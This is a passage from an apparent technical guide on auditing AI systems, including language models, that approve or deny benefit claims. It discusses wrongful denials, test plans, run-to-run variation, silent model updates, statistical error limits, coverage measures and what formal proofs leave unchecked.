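Changing the household size from five to three leaves both answers the same, so size is not the cause. Copying the lower income makes M approve, and copying the lower medical costs makes R deny, so the auditor undoes both changes. The auditor can still lower both amounts gradually, to an income of 2,501 dollars and medical costs of 1 dollar. R approves that household and M denies it, but M approves it at an income of 2,500 dollars. This suggests that M applies the limit to gross income.

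This procedure may not find the smallest difference, because the result can depend on the order of the changes. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) notes that the black-box methods it compares, which search for small edits that change a decision, are not guaranteed to find the smallest edit either. The shortened case is a new case, so it needs the same checks as the original.

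One fault can cause millions of violations, so the auditor should group them by likely cause before reporting them. It is useful to group them by both the route by which R approves the case and the facts that still matter after shortening. For example, denials of disabled people with medical bills would form one group, and denials of households of eight with no medical costs another. The auditor can then exclude the first group from the search to look for other faults that a common fault might hide.

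After the agency repairs M, the model should pass all the cases that were violations before, but it can learn those cases without learning the rule. Ghamizi and colleagues retrained a model on the cases their search had produced, and the same search then failed under similar conditions, though a different search might still have succeeded.

Under the household rule, a repair could fix only some of M's violations. If M ignores medical costs, 96% of its violations involve costs of 400 dollars or more. If an agency retrained M on a random sample of those violations, M might learn to subtract large costs but still ignore small ones. Retesting on the old cases could easily miss the remaining fault, whereas testing new cases at the highest eligible income would reveal it after about ten queries on average.

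## When a language model decides from the case file

A benefits case usually arrives as documents, such as a letter from the applicant, pay slips, a doctor's note and receipts. An agency can give a language model the text of these documents and the written rules, and ask it to approve or deny the case. The strictness bound stays the same, but most of the methods in the earlier sections no longer apply.

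Those methods need a fixed list of features, and a case file has none. M has to find the income, household size, disability and medical costs in the text, and anything else there can also affect its answer. M's answers may also vary between runs. Proving the property for all inputs is infeasible for models of this size, and so is testing every file. If one household's letter has ten sentences and each could take five forms, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions of that letter.

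### Missed facts, misapplied rules and added criteria

Take the household of three with a disabled member, an income of 2,700 dollars and medical costs of 300 dollars. R approves it. M might deny it because of

- a *missed fact*: M overlooks the doctor's note, or takes 300 dollars for 30
- a *misapplied rule*: M finds all four facts but compares gross income with the limit
- an *added criterion*: M requires something that the rules do not, such as medical costs of at least 400 dollars, or gives weight to the applicant's spelling.

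Each fault needs a different repair. If M misapplies the rules, the agency can have M extract the facts and let R decide, but this does not help if M misses a fact. If M adds a criterion, the criterion may come from old case files that the agency shows to M, in which case the agency can remove those files.

### How often models miss facts

Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested four AI systems on unemployment insurance in Colorado. They wrote 250 questions with help from the state's labour department and gave every system the statutes and the official guidance. When the file was complete, the systems correctly judged 75% to 91% of eligible claimants and 90% to 96% of ineligible ones.

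In 56% of the questions, the researchers withheld one to four facts that an official would need, so the right answer was "inconclusive". Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied 68% of these cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Such a denial is not necessarily a violation, because R may be undetermined or may require the applicant to supply the fact. But a model that treats a missing fact as unfavourable will probably do the same with a fact it has overlooked.

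Telling the models to defer when information was missing also made them less accurate on complete cases. GPT 5.2 correctly deferred in 90% of incomplete cases, up from 30%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. For an eligible applicant with a complete file, a deferral is an extra document request of the kind discussed earlier. A more elaborate system built on Sonnet 4.5 avoided most of this trade-off. It listed each legal requirement, looked for the matching fact in the file, and reviewed the gaps before deciding. It decided correctly for 93% of eligible claimants and in 89% of incomplete cases. All these models are about a year old, so current ones may do better.

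A model's findings can also differ between runs. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), researchers had one model extract the legal issues from 50 court judgments twice, with identical settings. The model's two lists scored 78% for overlap, compared with 88% for the lists of two human experts, where 100% means identical lists.

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) tests a prototype that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to check company loan applications against the lending policy of Erste Bank in Austria. The model first turned the policy's 90 paragraphs into rules. This step was stable, with 33 of the 37 distinct rules appearing in all five runs. The model then checked 11 real applications against a final set of 36 rules, for a total of 396 checks.

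Those applications contained 13 known policy exceptions, meaning departures from the policy that the bank may permit but must document. The checker marked 11 of them. In one miss, the model identified the exception but marked the rule as met because the application already disclosed it. In the other, the new loan lacked covenants, which are promises such as keeping a financial ratio above a certain level. The file ended with a list of covenants from an earlier loan, and the model could not determine which loan they belonged to.

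Both misses were lenient, so they are weak evidence about wrongful denials. The checker's tendency to over-flag is more relevant. Voboril considers over-flagging preferable to overlooking problems because a person reviews the flags, but if an agency turned flags into denials, every false flag that decided a case would wrongly deny someone. The study gives no rate of false flags because an expert reviewed only selected findings. Another 25 checks ended in "missing information", mostly because a rule referred to documents that the checker could not open, so an applicant who supplied everything could still appear to have left something out.

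### Nested exceptions

The tests in *Confidently Wrong* isolate misapplied rules, because the models received the facts as labelled fields and had nothing to extract. The 225 scenarios covered two requirements for British citizenship, an invented law on certifying spacecraft crews, and an invented construction insurance policy. The last two contain nested exceptions of the form "required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". For example, the spacecraft law has a flight-readiness rule with several layers:

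- an applicant needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence
- applicants aged 60 or over are exempt
- that exemption does not apply to orbital missions
- anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence is therefore exempt. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both denied this applicant on all three runs.

Opus wrongly denied seven of the 68 spacecraft applicants. The researchers reran each of the seven cases ten times and got no correct answers in the 70 trials, so a majority vote over several runs would not have helped. Every error by any model in the March baseline was a wrongful denial. The strongest models made no errors on the citizenship requirements, which offer several routes but no nested exceptions, and GPT-5.4 also decided every spacecraft case correctly.

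In a revised prompt, the researchers told Opus to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. Wrongful denials fell from seven to four, but the model approved 20 ineligible applicants, including one with 499 flight hours. The revised prompt does better on the strictness bound, but an agency that also limits leniency would probably reject it.

By April, most of the failures had disappeared, although the model names were the same. Opus 4.6 now got 67 of the 68 spacecraft cases right, and GPT-5.4 no longer made either of its two errors on the insurance policy. Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse, falling from 62 correct spacecraft cases to 60. The researchers responded by writing 20 harder insurance cases. Three of the four model set-ups they tried approved a claim that the policy excludes, so the models no longer erred only by being too strict. The newest model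 tested, Claude Opus 4.7, got all 68 spacecraft cases right.

The researchers work for Aethis, which sells the rule engine they compared with the models. The engine scored 100%, but that was almost guaranteed because the engine ran the same coded rules that defined the correct answers. The researchers also wrote 20 of the spacecraft cases after seeing where models failed, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how often models would fail on ordinary applications. The 70 failed trials are still good evidence that a model can make the same wrongful denial every time.

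A fairer comparison used nine tasks from LegalBench, a public set of legal questions. A language model extracted the facts and the engine applied the rule. Together they answered 94.8% of 949 cases correctly, compared with 92.6% for Opus 4.7 alone and 91.8% for Sonnet 4.6 alone. The advantage was largest on rules with several parts. On six randomly chosen tasks, most of which involved little more than classifying a single clause, the lead over the two Claude models was too small to rule out chance. Splitting the work therefore seems most useful for policies with many exceptions.

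### How past cases change the decision

Some systems search a store of old files and show M the most similar ones. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, measured how this affected the decisions of seven models, most of them from late 2026. They paraphrased nine public policies, such as Airbnb's refund policy and the rules on relief from US tax penalties, and wrote requests under them. They kept 65 close calls, meaning requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in 25% to 75% of trial runs.

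M received each request with three nearly identical past cases. To measure the effect of the recorded decisions, the researchers kept the facts of the past cases and switched all three decisions from "deny" to "approve". To measure the effect of the facts, they removed the recorded decisions and replaced past cases that deserved denial with ones that deserved approval. The table shows the change in the approval rate, in percentage points.

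| Model | Labels switched to "approve" | Facts switched to deserving cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not significant) | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not significant) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not significant) | −27.2 |

Four of the models tended to copy the recorded decisions. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect on every model. Stronger past cases made approval less likely, apparently because they made the present request look weak. In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after about ten minutes. DeepSeek denied the refund all six times when the request appeared beside unlabelled cases in which guests had no hot water or no running water at all, or the host had cancelled. It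 approved the refund every time when the unlabelled cases involved trivial or self-inflicted problems.

Instructions only partly reduced the label effect. Telling DeepSeek "Do not rely on the recorded decisions of past cases" lowered it from 39.0 to 29.1 points, and a warning that past decisions might contain mistakes lowered it to 21.8. When a keyword search chose the past cases and the researchers reversed every stored label, DeepSeek's decisions moved 24.9 points towards the wrong labels. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no such shift, but even correctly labelled past cases lowered their agreement with a panel of human annotators, by 19.7 and 15.4 points respectively. Without past cases, GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with the panel in 94.9% of decisions.

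Most of these changed decisions would not be violations. The annotators judged 40 of the requests and found that the policy did not directly decide 35 of them, so R would be undetermined on those 35. The experiments show that the models use information the rules do not mention, but not whether that information could make them deny a clearly eligible applicant. An agency whose system retrieves old files should test for this. If the files come from the office that ignored medical costs below 400 dollars, M could start ignoring those costs too, even though nobody trained it on the files.

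### The applicant's way of writing

A model can also respond to how people write. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. Some of the questions were about US government benefits and supplied all the relevant facts. Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B were both less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they were eligible, although eligibility did not depend on gender.

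Style may not be the only cause, because the conversations also covered different topics and some people may have stated their gender. Kearney and colleagues measured whether the answers were consistent across groups, not whether they were correct, so the gap could come from wrongful approvals of men as well as wrongful denials of others. Both models are small by current standards. The result is a reason to test different writing styles, but it cannot show how often a model denies an eligible person a benefit because of their style.

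### Changes between runs

Developers can reduce a model's randomness by setting its *temperature* to 0, which makes it choose the most likely next word at every step, but some variation remains. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models judge chatbot answers ten times each, with the model version fixed and the temperature at 0. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between identical runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. A likely cause is that providers process many requests together, which changes how the computer rounds intermediate results.

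The verdicts changed mostly in close calls. On items where the main model's verdict ever changed, about 40% of its verdicts changed. The study's task was comparing chatbot answers, not deciding benefits, but a tester should expect the same pattern and repeat runs most often for files that only just qualify.

### Changes under the same model name

Opus 4.6 improved between March and April, which suggests that a provider can change a model without changing its name. The evidence is indirect because the researchers could not inspect the model. They had also corrected one result and withdrawn another because they suspected faults in their test software. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar change in ChatGPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues tested it twice through the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful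 to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine model providers disclose. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but general names often point to whichever version is current. For example, "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024, but DeepSeek has replaced the model behind it several times. Only two providers publish a central list of the versions their general names refer to.

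A dated name is safer, but providers can still change the hidden instructions, safety filters or search tools around a model. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the safety evaluation. Six had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside testing. An agency can avoid much of this uncertainty by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

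### A test plan for letters and pay slips

A tester can extend the earlier idea of writing files from known facts into a full test plan for the household rule.

1. **Generate the facts.** Choose about 200 eligible households, with the same mix of boundary and other cases as in the black-box search. Add some ineligible ones to expose a model that approves everybody.
2. **Compute R** from the four numbers and store the answer where M cannot see it.
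3. **Write five versions of each file** that contain the same facts.
4. **Check the files.** Ask someone who has not seen the original numbers to extract them from each file. If their numbers differ, correct the file. This prevents the false alarms that arise when rewording changes the meaning.
5. **Run each file five times** through the complete system, with the same instructions, past cases and filters that real applicants would face.
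6. **Compare each answer with R**, and investigate every denial of an eligible household.

For the household of three with an income of 2,700 dollars, the five versions could be:

- a short letter that states every fact plainly, with two pay slips for 1,350 dollars each
- a long letter that mentions the disability only in passing
- a letter in informal English with spelling mistakes
- a letter that gives no total for medical costs, with monthly pharmacy bills for 140, 90 and 70 dollars
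- the plain letter plus an old pay slip from a job that the applicant has left.

The last version imitates the old covenants that confused the loan checker. If the system retrieves past cases, the tester should also run some files without those cases. Another set of files can leave out a necessary fact, but the tester should count denials of these separately because R may be undetermined for them.

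M's instructions also need to be worded as they are in the real system. In the LegalBench tests, GPT-5.4 classified 54% of one set of contract clauses correctly when its prompt included sample questions and answers, and 93% without them.

A simple program can compare M's answers with R, so using another language model as the judge would add an avoidable source of error. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, describe a method for testing models against any written rulebook, with four test questions for each rule. One model's compliance score varied by as much as 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on which of three models judged it.

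The program should record answers it cannot interpret separately from denials. *Confidently Wrong* initially reported that GPT-5.3 solved 27% of a set of insurance cases. The figure rose to 64% after a setting that had cut off some answers was corrected. But if the agency's real system treats a cut-off answer as a denial, the tester should count it as one, because the applicant would be denied.

### How many runs a case needs

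The number of runs a tester needs depends on how rare a denial they want to detect. If M denies a file with probability d on each run, the chance of seeing at least one denial in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

| Chance of denial on each run | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Five runs, the minimum that Ayyagari recommends for model judges, will catch 97% of the files that M denies half the time but only 41% of those it denies one time in ten. Running every file 299 times would catch far more, but the plan's 200 households already need 200 × 5 × 5 = 5,000 runs. Testing new households and new wordings is usually more useful than repeating the same files, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as Opus 4.6 did in March.

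If M denies an eligible file in any of its first five runs, the tester should run that file another 30 times. Suppose M denies it in three of those 30 runs. Under the strict version of the bound, the file is a violation. The tester should also report the denial rate, which here is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%. This estimate should exclude the first five runs. The tester picked the file because those runs included a denial, so counting them would inflate the rate.

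The sum of the rates is the expected number of wrongful denials if every file goes through the system once. Ten files with a rate of 10% each add one to this total between them, as does one file that M always denies. The report should still list these cases separately, because an applicant in the first group might succeed by reapplying and the other applicant never would.

An agency could reduce occasional denials by running M three times and approving if any run approves. If the runs are independent, this lowers a 10% chance of denial to 0.1%. It also makes the system more lenient towards ineligible applicants, and it doesn't change the result for files that M always denies.

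### Finding the source of a denial

The reasons M gives for a denial can be incomplete, which limits their use for sorting violations. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) examines how 20 models explained denials under several sets of rules, including those for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family was ineligible for public housing both because it had too many assets and because it owned a suitable home. Gemma 4 12B mentioned only the assets, so a family that reduced its assets in response would have been denied again. Among explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% had this kind of gap. The denials in that study were correct, but M could also give one reason for a wrongful denial and leave out another.

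Changing what M receives is more reliable:

1. Add a correct list of the four facts to the file. If M now approves, it had probably missed a fact.
2. If M still denies, give it only the four facts and the written rules. If it now approves, something else in the file, or a past case shown with it, was acting as an added criterion.
3. If M denies even then, it is misapplying the rules or has added a criterion about the facts themselves. Varying the numbers can help tell these apart. For example, if M approves the household once its costs reach 400 dollars and its income rises by the same amount, M is probably applying a minimum.

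Each step needs repeated runs, because if M denies a file only one time in ten, it will usually approve the file on a single run after any change, even one that has no effect. A file can also have more than one fault, so the tester should run the original version again after each repair.

The same caution applies when the agency compares results from before and after an update. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of a judging model's results for individual prompts changed when researchers reran the test without changing anything. They had chosen two closely matched systems for the model to compare, so this rate is probably unusually high. Still, if M denies a file it approved before the update, the change may be ordinary variation, and only further runs can show whether M has become stricter.

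To detect silent changes, the agency can set aside about 50 eligible files, most of them close to the limit, and run them through M every week. It should log the exact model version, instructions, rule text and stored cases each time. If the denial rate rises by more than its usual weekly variation, the agency should repeat the full test and send M's denials to a caseworker until it knows the cause.

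## What passed tests and completed proofs leave unchecked

An agency runs M on 3,000 eligible applications, chosen at random, and M approves them all. M may still deny some eligible people. If M wrongly denies a share p of eligible applicants, the chance of finding no violation in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the p for which this chance is 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, where ln is the natural logarithm
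- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

For 3,000 cases the limit is 0.1%. If a million eligible people apply, M could wrongly deny up to 1,000 of them. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, the chance of finding no wrongful denials in a sample of this size would be at most one in 20.

A single violation in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%. After a repair, the agency needs a new sample to bring the limit back to 0.1%, because the repair may work only on the old files.

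### Small groups and repeated files

A group that makes up 2% of eligible applicants contributes only about 60 of the 3,000 cases, so its own limit is 3/60, or 5%. The group includes 20,000 of the million applicants, and 5% of 20,000 is 1,000 people. All the wrongful denials that the overall result allows could therefore fall on this group.

To reach a limit of 0.1% for the group, the agency needs the files of 3,000 group members. If it sampled from all eligible applicants instead of selecting group members directly, it would need about 150,000 files. An agency that reports on 20 groups has 20 chances of being wrong, so each limit has to rise to about 6/n for all 20 to hold together with 95% confidence.

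The cases must also be independent. The test plan for letters and pay slips runs 200 households 25 times each, for 5,000 runs in total. Runs for the same household share the same facts, so the right n is 200 and the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%, rather than the 0.06% that 5,000 independent runs would give. The 1.5% figure also requires a random sample of households, but the plan deliberately includes many near the income limit.

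Reviewing only denials requires fewer files, since every violation is a denial. Suppose M denies 100,000 applications a year, and experts re-examine a random 3,000 of these denials from the original documents and find that all were correct. Then at most about 0.1% of the denials, or 100 a year, are wrongful.

### Whom the limit covers

The limit applies only to the population the agency sampled. Suppose M wrongly denies 5% of the households that qualify through medical costs, and nobody else. If these households were 1% of last year's eligible applicants, M's overall rate of wrongful denial was 0.05%, and a sample of 3,000 files from that year would have a 22% chance of containing no violation. Next year the agency takes over a programme for disabled people, and these households' share of eligible applicants rises to 20%. M has not changed, but its rate is now 1%, ten times the limit from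 the clean sample.

A tester can't infer an error rate from cases picked because they seem likely to fail. For example, a model might follow R except that it denies every household with no income, perhaps because it treats a zero as a missing figure. It would pass all 16,008 minimal eligible cases, since each has an income of at least 1,500 dollars. The 3/n rule would then give an upper limit of 0.019% on the error rate, but the model wrongly denies 0.027% of eligible whole-dollar cases.

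The reverse mistake is to treat the hit rate of a search as M's error rate. If a targeted search finds 40 violations in 1,000 queries, M breaks the bound, but it may deny far fewer than 4% of eligible applicants. An agency therefore needs a random sample to put an upper limit on M's error rate and targeted cases to find faults, and should report the two separately.

### Coverage of rules, exceptions and boundaries

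For targeted cases, testers often report *coverage*, the share of a list of targets that the tests reach. The most natural list for a written policy is its rules and exceptions. The household rule has two routes to approval, so two cases cover both:

- a person living alone with an income of 1,000 dollars
- a household of three with a disabled member, an income of 2,900 dollars and medical costs of 500 dollars.

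Finding such cases in long statutes requires software. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) describes a tool for laws written in the programming language Catala. The tool runs the coded law on one set of facts and records every condition it checks. It then reverses one of these conditions and uses a solver to find facts that satisfy the changed set of conditions, so the next run takes a different path. It repeats this until no new path remains or time runs out.

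In one small example, the tax rate is 20%, but 10% for households that earn 10,000 dollars or less and 15% for households with three or more children. The law does not specify the rate for a household that meets both conditions. The tool can generate such a household as a test case, and a lawyer then has to decide what the law means. For the French housing benefits, the tool generated 186,390 test cases in under seven hours of computing time, covering every branch of the code.

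Full coverage of this kind guarantees at least one case for each branch of R, but much less about M, which need not have the same branches. A model that ignores medical costs below 400 dollars approves both cases above.

Boundary cases are a stricter target. If M is monotone and approves every minimal eligible case, it is never stricter than the reference policy. If M isn't monotone, the result covers only the cases tested. In *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs*, Guo, Li and Tsuchiya (2025) inserted faults, such as off-by-one limits, into eight programs and tested them with boundary inputs written by a language model. These inputs were good at detecting common boundary faults, but the model had difficulty with complex or less common inputs. The study only modestly supports including boundary cases, because the faults were artificial and the programs were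 ordinary code rather than learned policies.

### Combinations of feature values

Some faults appear only when several facts occur together. *Pairwise testing* picks a few values for each fact and includes every pair of values in at least one case. For the household rule, a tester could use

- household sizes of 1, 3 and 8
- medical costs of 0, 300 and 1,000 dollars
- with and without an elderly or disabled member
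- no income, half the highest income that R approves, and the highest income that R approves.

These values make 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 eligible cases, and nine of them are enough to cover every pair.

| Household size | Medical costs | Elderly or disabled member | Income level | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No | None | 0 |
| 1 | 300 | Yes | Half | 900 |
| 1 | 1,000 | No | Highest | 1,500 |
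| 3 | 0 | Yes | Half | 1,250 |
| 3 | 300 | No | Highest | 2,500 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Yes | None | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | Yes | Highest | 5,000 |
| 8 | 300 | Yes | None | 0 |
| 8 | 1,000 | No | Half | 2,500 |

A model that never subtracts medical costs approves all nine rows. Only a case with a disabled member, some medical costs and an income above the gross limit can expose the error, and no row has all three. A test set that covers every combination of three values needs 27 of the 54 cases, and it exposes the error.

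The next table compares test sets on four faulty models. The random cases come from all eligible whole-dollar cases, each equally likely.

| Fault in M | One case per route | 16,008 minimal cases | 9 cases covering pairs | 27 cases covering triples | 3,000 random cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never subtracts medical costs | Found | Found | Missed | Found | Found |
| Ignores medical costs below 400 dollars | Missed | Found | Missed | Found | Found |
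| Denies 10,000 eligible cases in one small region | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | 22% chance |
| Denies everyone with no income | Missed | Missed | Found | Found | 55% chance |

Running all 54 cases would still miss the small faulty region, because none of the chosen values falls inside it. The guarantee covers only combinations of the values the tester picked. It also depends on how the tester defines the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for tests that combine altered images with altered text. The suite above measures income relative to R's limit. If it used fixed dollar amounts instead, the medical-cost fault would also depend on household size, and a suite that covers all triples might miss it.

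The evidence for testing combinations comes from studies of ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most failures, and that all or nearly all failures involve no more than six. In several studies, tests that covered combinations of four to six values found every fault that exhaustive testing found. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which testing pairs exposed over 70% of faults and testing triples about 90%. Their own experiments used 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects, and found that the share of value combinations a suite covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults.

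This is less certain to carry over to learned policies. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests deep learning systems, notes that the method assumes most failures involve only a few factors. A programmer's mistake is often in a single condition that uses two or three variables, but a trained network combines all its inputs, so its faults may depend on many of them.

### Neuron coverage and its critics

*Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it and argued that it measured the thoroughness of a test much better than counting which lines of code had run. On three networks that classify handwritten digits, the full test set of 10,000 images covered 57.7% to 83.6% of the units.

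Full neuron coverage guarantees only that each unit's output exceeded a chosen threshold in at least one test. Network A, from the section on proofs, has one unit, which switches on when a person living alone earns more than 500 dollars. With a threshold of 0, a single test at 600 dollars therefore gives 100% coverage. The network approves that person, so the test passes, but it still wrongly denies everyone with an income from 1,201 to 1,500 dollars.

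Researchers soon disputed the link between neuron coverage and finding faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier successes probably came from the adversarial search used to generate the tests, not from the coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues built 2,095 test suites for eight networks, using attacks they modified to raise coverage. Only two of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative one. They warned against making coverage the goal of test generation, though they did not call it useless.

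A replication on nine models, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), had similar results. A search guided by coverage exposed fewer defects than one that followed the network's gradients. Retraining on examples that raised coverage produced no better models than retraining on examples that did not.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, responded by proposing a new measure to replace neuron coverage. They argued that a measure should consider how the outputs of a whole layer vary together, because units do not work independently. They reported that their measure correlated with both a test suite's diversity and its ability to reveal faults.

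Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that this measure also has problems. Because it uses variance, adding tests can lower its value. If two tests give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had proposed counting only the tests that raise the value, but the result then varies with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

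The best evidence on neuron coverage in language models comes from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026). Across several coverage measures, inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than harmless noise did. The measures worked better for comparing how varied test suites were, ranking them correctly in 26 of 33 set-ups. The study used old models, such as Llama-2 and BERT, but nothing in the results suggests that high neuron coverage would be good evidence for the strictness bound. An agency that can inspect the internals of a small model would do better to attempt a proof.

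### Measuring the share of cases that fail

An ordinary proof attempt either shows that there are no violations or finds one counterexample. *Quantitative verification* calculates or bounds the size of the part of the input space where the policy fails.

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) measures how much of the input space violates a fairness property, which requires that changing a sensitive attribute, such as age, does not change the prediction. Its tool, BoxQTE, uses a solver to find pairs of boxes (regions where the ensemble's score is constant) that contain counterexamples, then adds up the sizes of the failing regions. It can report limits on this total at any time, based on the regions it has finished.

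The strictness bound needs only one copy of the model. Take the two-tree model from the section on proofs, which decides cases for households of three with a disabled member. R approves 7,005,501 whole-dollar cases of this kind. The count could proceed as follows:

1. Incomes up to 2,500 dollars contain 71.4% of these cases, and M approves them all. The share of violations is therefore between 0 and 28.6%.
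2. Among incomes above 2,500 dollars with medical costs below 400, M denies all 79,800 eligible cases. The share is now between 1.1% and 28.6%.
3. M approves the remaining cases, with medical costs of 400 dollars or more. The share is exactly 79,800/7,005,501, or about 1.1%.

If the calculation had stopped after step 2, the agency would already have known that M breaks the bound, but not how badly.

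BoxQTE settled all 25 main test problems, in 131 seconds on average. A rival approach that repeatedly splits the input space into smaller regions settled at most nine within the ten-minute limit. The models were small, with 50 trees of depth three. Zhao and colleagues warn that the work rises steeply with ensemble size because the number of boxes typically grows exponentially.

A model that fails on a tiny share of inputs can still fail in a huge number of cases. In a model of German credit risk, changing age alone altered the prediction for only about 0.04% of inputs, yet the tool produced 999,987 counterexamples in 32 seconds. The best of four other testing tools found 1,930 in an hour.

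The share also gives every possible input equal weight, but applicants are not spread evenly across those inputs. The model that denies everyone with no income fails on 0.027% of eligible cases. But if one in ten eligible applicants has no income, it wrongly denies 100,000 of every million eligible applicants. Incomes also cluster at common wages and at the standard amounts of other benefits, so a fault at one of these figures can affect many people even though it covers a range of only a few dollars.

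An agency can correct for this because the method also shows where the failing regions are. It can count how many of last year's eligible applicants fall inside them and use that number to decide how urgent the repair is. Even if the count is zero, the regions could still harm next year's applicants, who may differ from last year's.

### What a proof takes for granted

A completed proof covers every case in its range, including rare ones that no sample would reach. But it is a proof about a formula, and the agency also has to check that the formula matches the system that applicants face:

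- **The right R.** If R lacks a route to approval, the proof says nothing about the people who qualify by that route.
- **The right input ranges.** Suppose the proof covers households of one to eight people, and M treats any larger household as having eight. A household of nine with an income of 5,200 dollars is within its limit of 5,500, but M applies the limit of 5,000 and denies it.
- **Exact arithmetic.** Many solvers calculate with exact numbers, while the live model rounds. Goutagny and colleagues note that Catala uses numbers of unlimited precision to avoid such errors. A learned model usually cannot, so it needs a margin at the threshold.
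- **The same preprocessing.** A household of three earns 570 dollars a week, which is 2,470 a month over a year, so it qualifies. The agency proves the bound for incomes calculated this way. However, the live software adds up the pay slips dated in the current month. In a month with five paydays, it gives M an income of 2,850 dollars, and M denies the household.
- **Correct facts.** The proof does not cover mistakes in reading the applicant's documents.
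- **An unchanged model.** After the proof, an engineer shrinks M by storing its parameters with fewer digits, and the weight on medical costs falls from 1 to 0.98. A household of three with a disabled member, an income of 3,500 dollars and medical costs of 1,000 has a net income of exactly 2,500, so R approves it. The smaller model calculates 2,520 and denies it.

Running the solver more cannot remove these gaps, but testing can reveal many of them. The most useful test is to have experts decide a random sample of real applications from the original documents, then compare their answers with the decisions the applicants received. Its limit of 3/n is much weaker than a proof, but it covers errors in document reading, preprocessing and R as well as in M.

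### What an assurance report should state

A report on the bound should give enough detail for somebody else to repeat the work and find its limits. It should include

- the exact versions of R, M, the preprocessing software and any filters that run after M, and for a language model also the instructions and stored past cases
- the set of cases X, how many of them R approves, and how many it leaves undetermined
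- how the agency ranks delays, partial awards and requests for documents
- what the solver proved, and every region where it ran out of time
- for random samples, the population, the dates, the number of independent cases, the violations, and the 95% limits overall and for each group
- for targeted tests, how the testers chose the cases and which combinations they covered, with no implied error rate
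- every confirmed violation, its cause, and whether the agency tested the repair on new cases
- who checked R against the written policy, and whether they were independent of the agency and the vendor.

For the household rule, the main finding might read: "Version 4 of the model approves every whole-dollar case that version 2 of the coded rules approves, for 14 of the 16 combinations of household size and whether any member is elderly or disabled. The solver did not finish for households of seven and eight with an elderly or disabled member. Experts also decided 3,000 random eligible applications from January to June and found that the model had wrongly denied none of them, so the wrongful denial rate among eligible applicants in that period is probably below 0.1%. Only 60 of these applications came from the households the solver did not finish, so we can say only that the rate for that group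 is probably below 5%."

The largest households with elderly or disabled members have the weakest protection. A report that stated only "no violations found" would not show this.

### What should trigger a retest

Goutagny and colleagues point out that frequent changes in the law make testing by hand costly. A rule change can also cause M to violate the bound even if M stays the same. If the agency raises every income limit by 50 dollars in January, a person living alone on 1,530 dollars becomes eligible, but a model that copied the old rules exactly still rejects them, which violates the bound.

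Not every change requires the agency to repeat everything.

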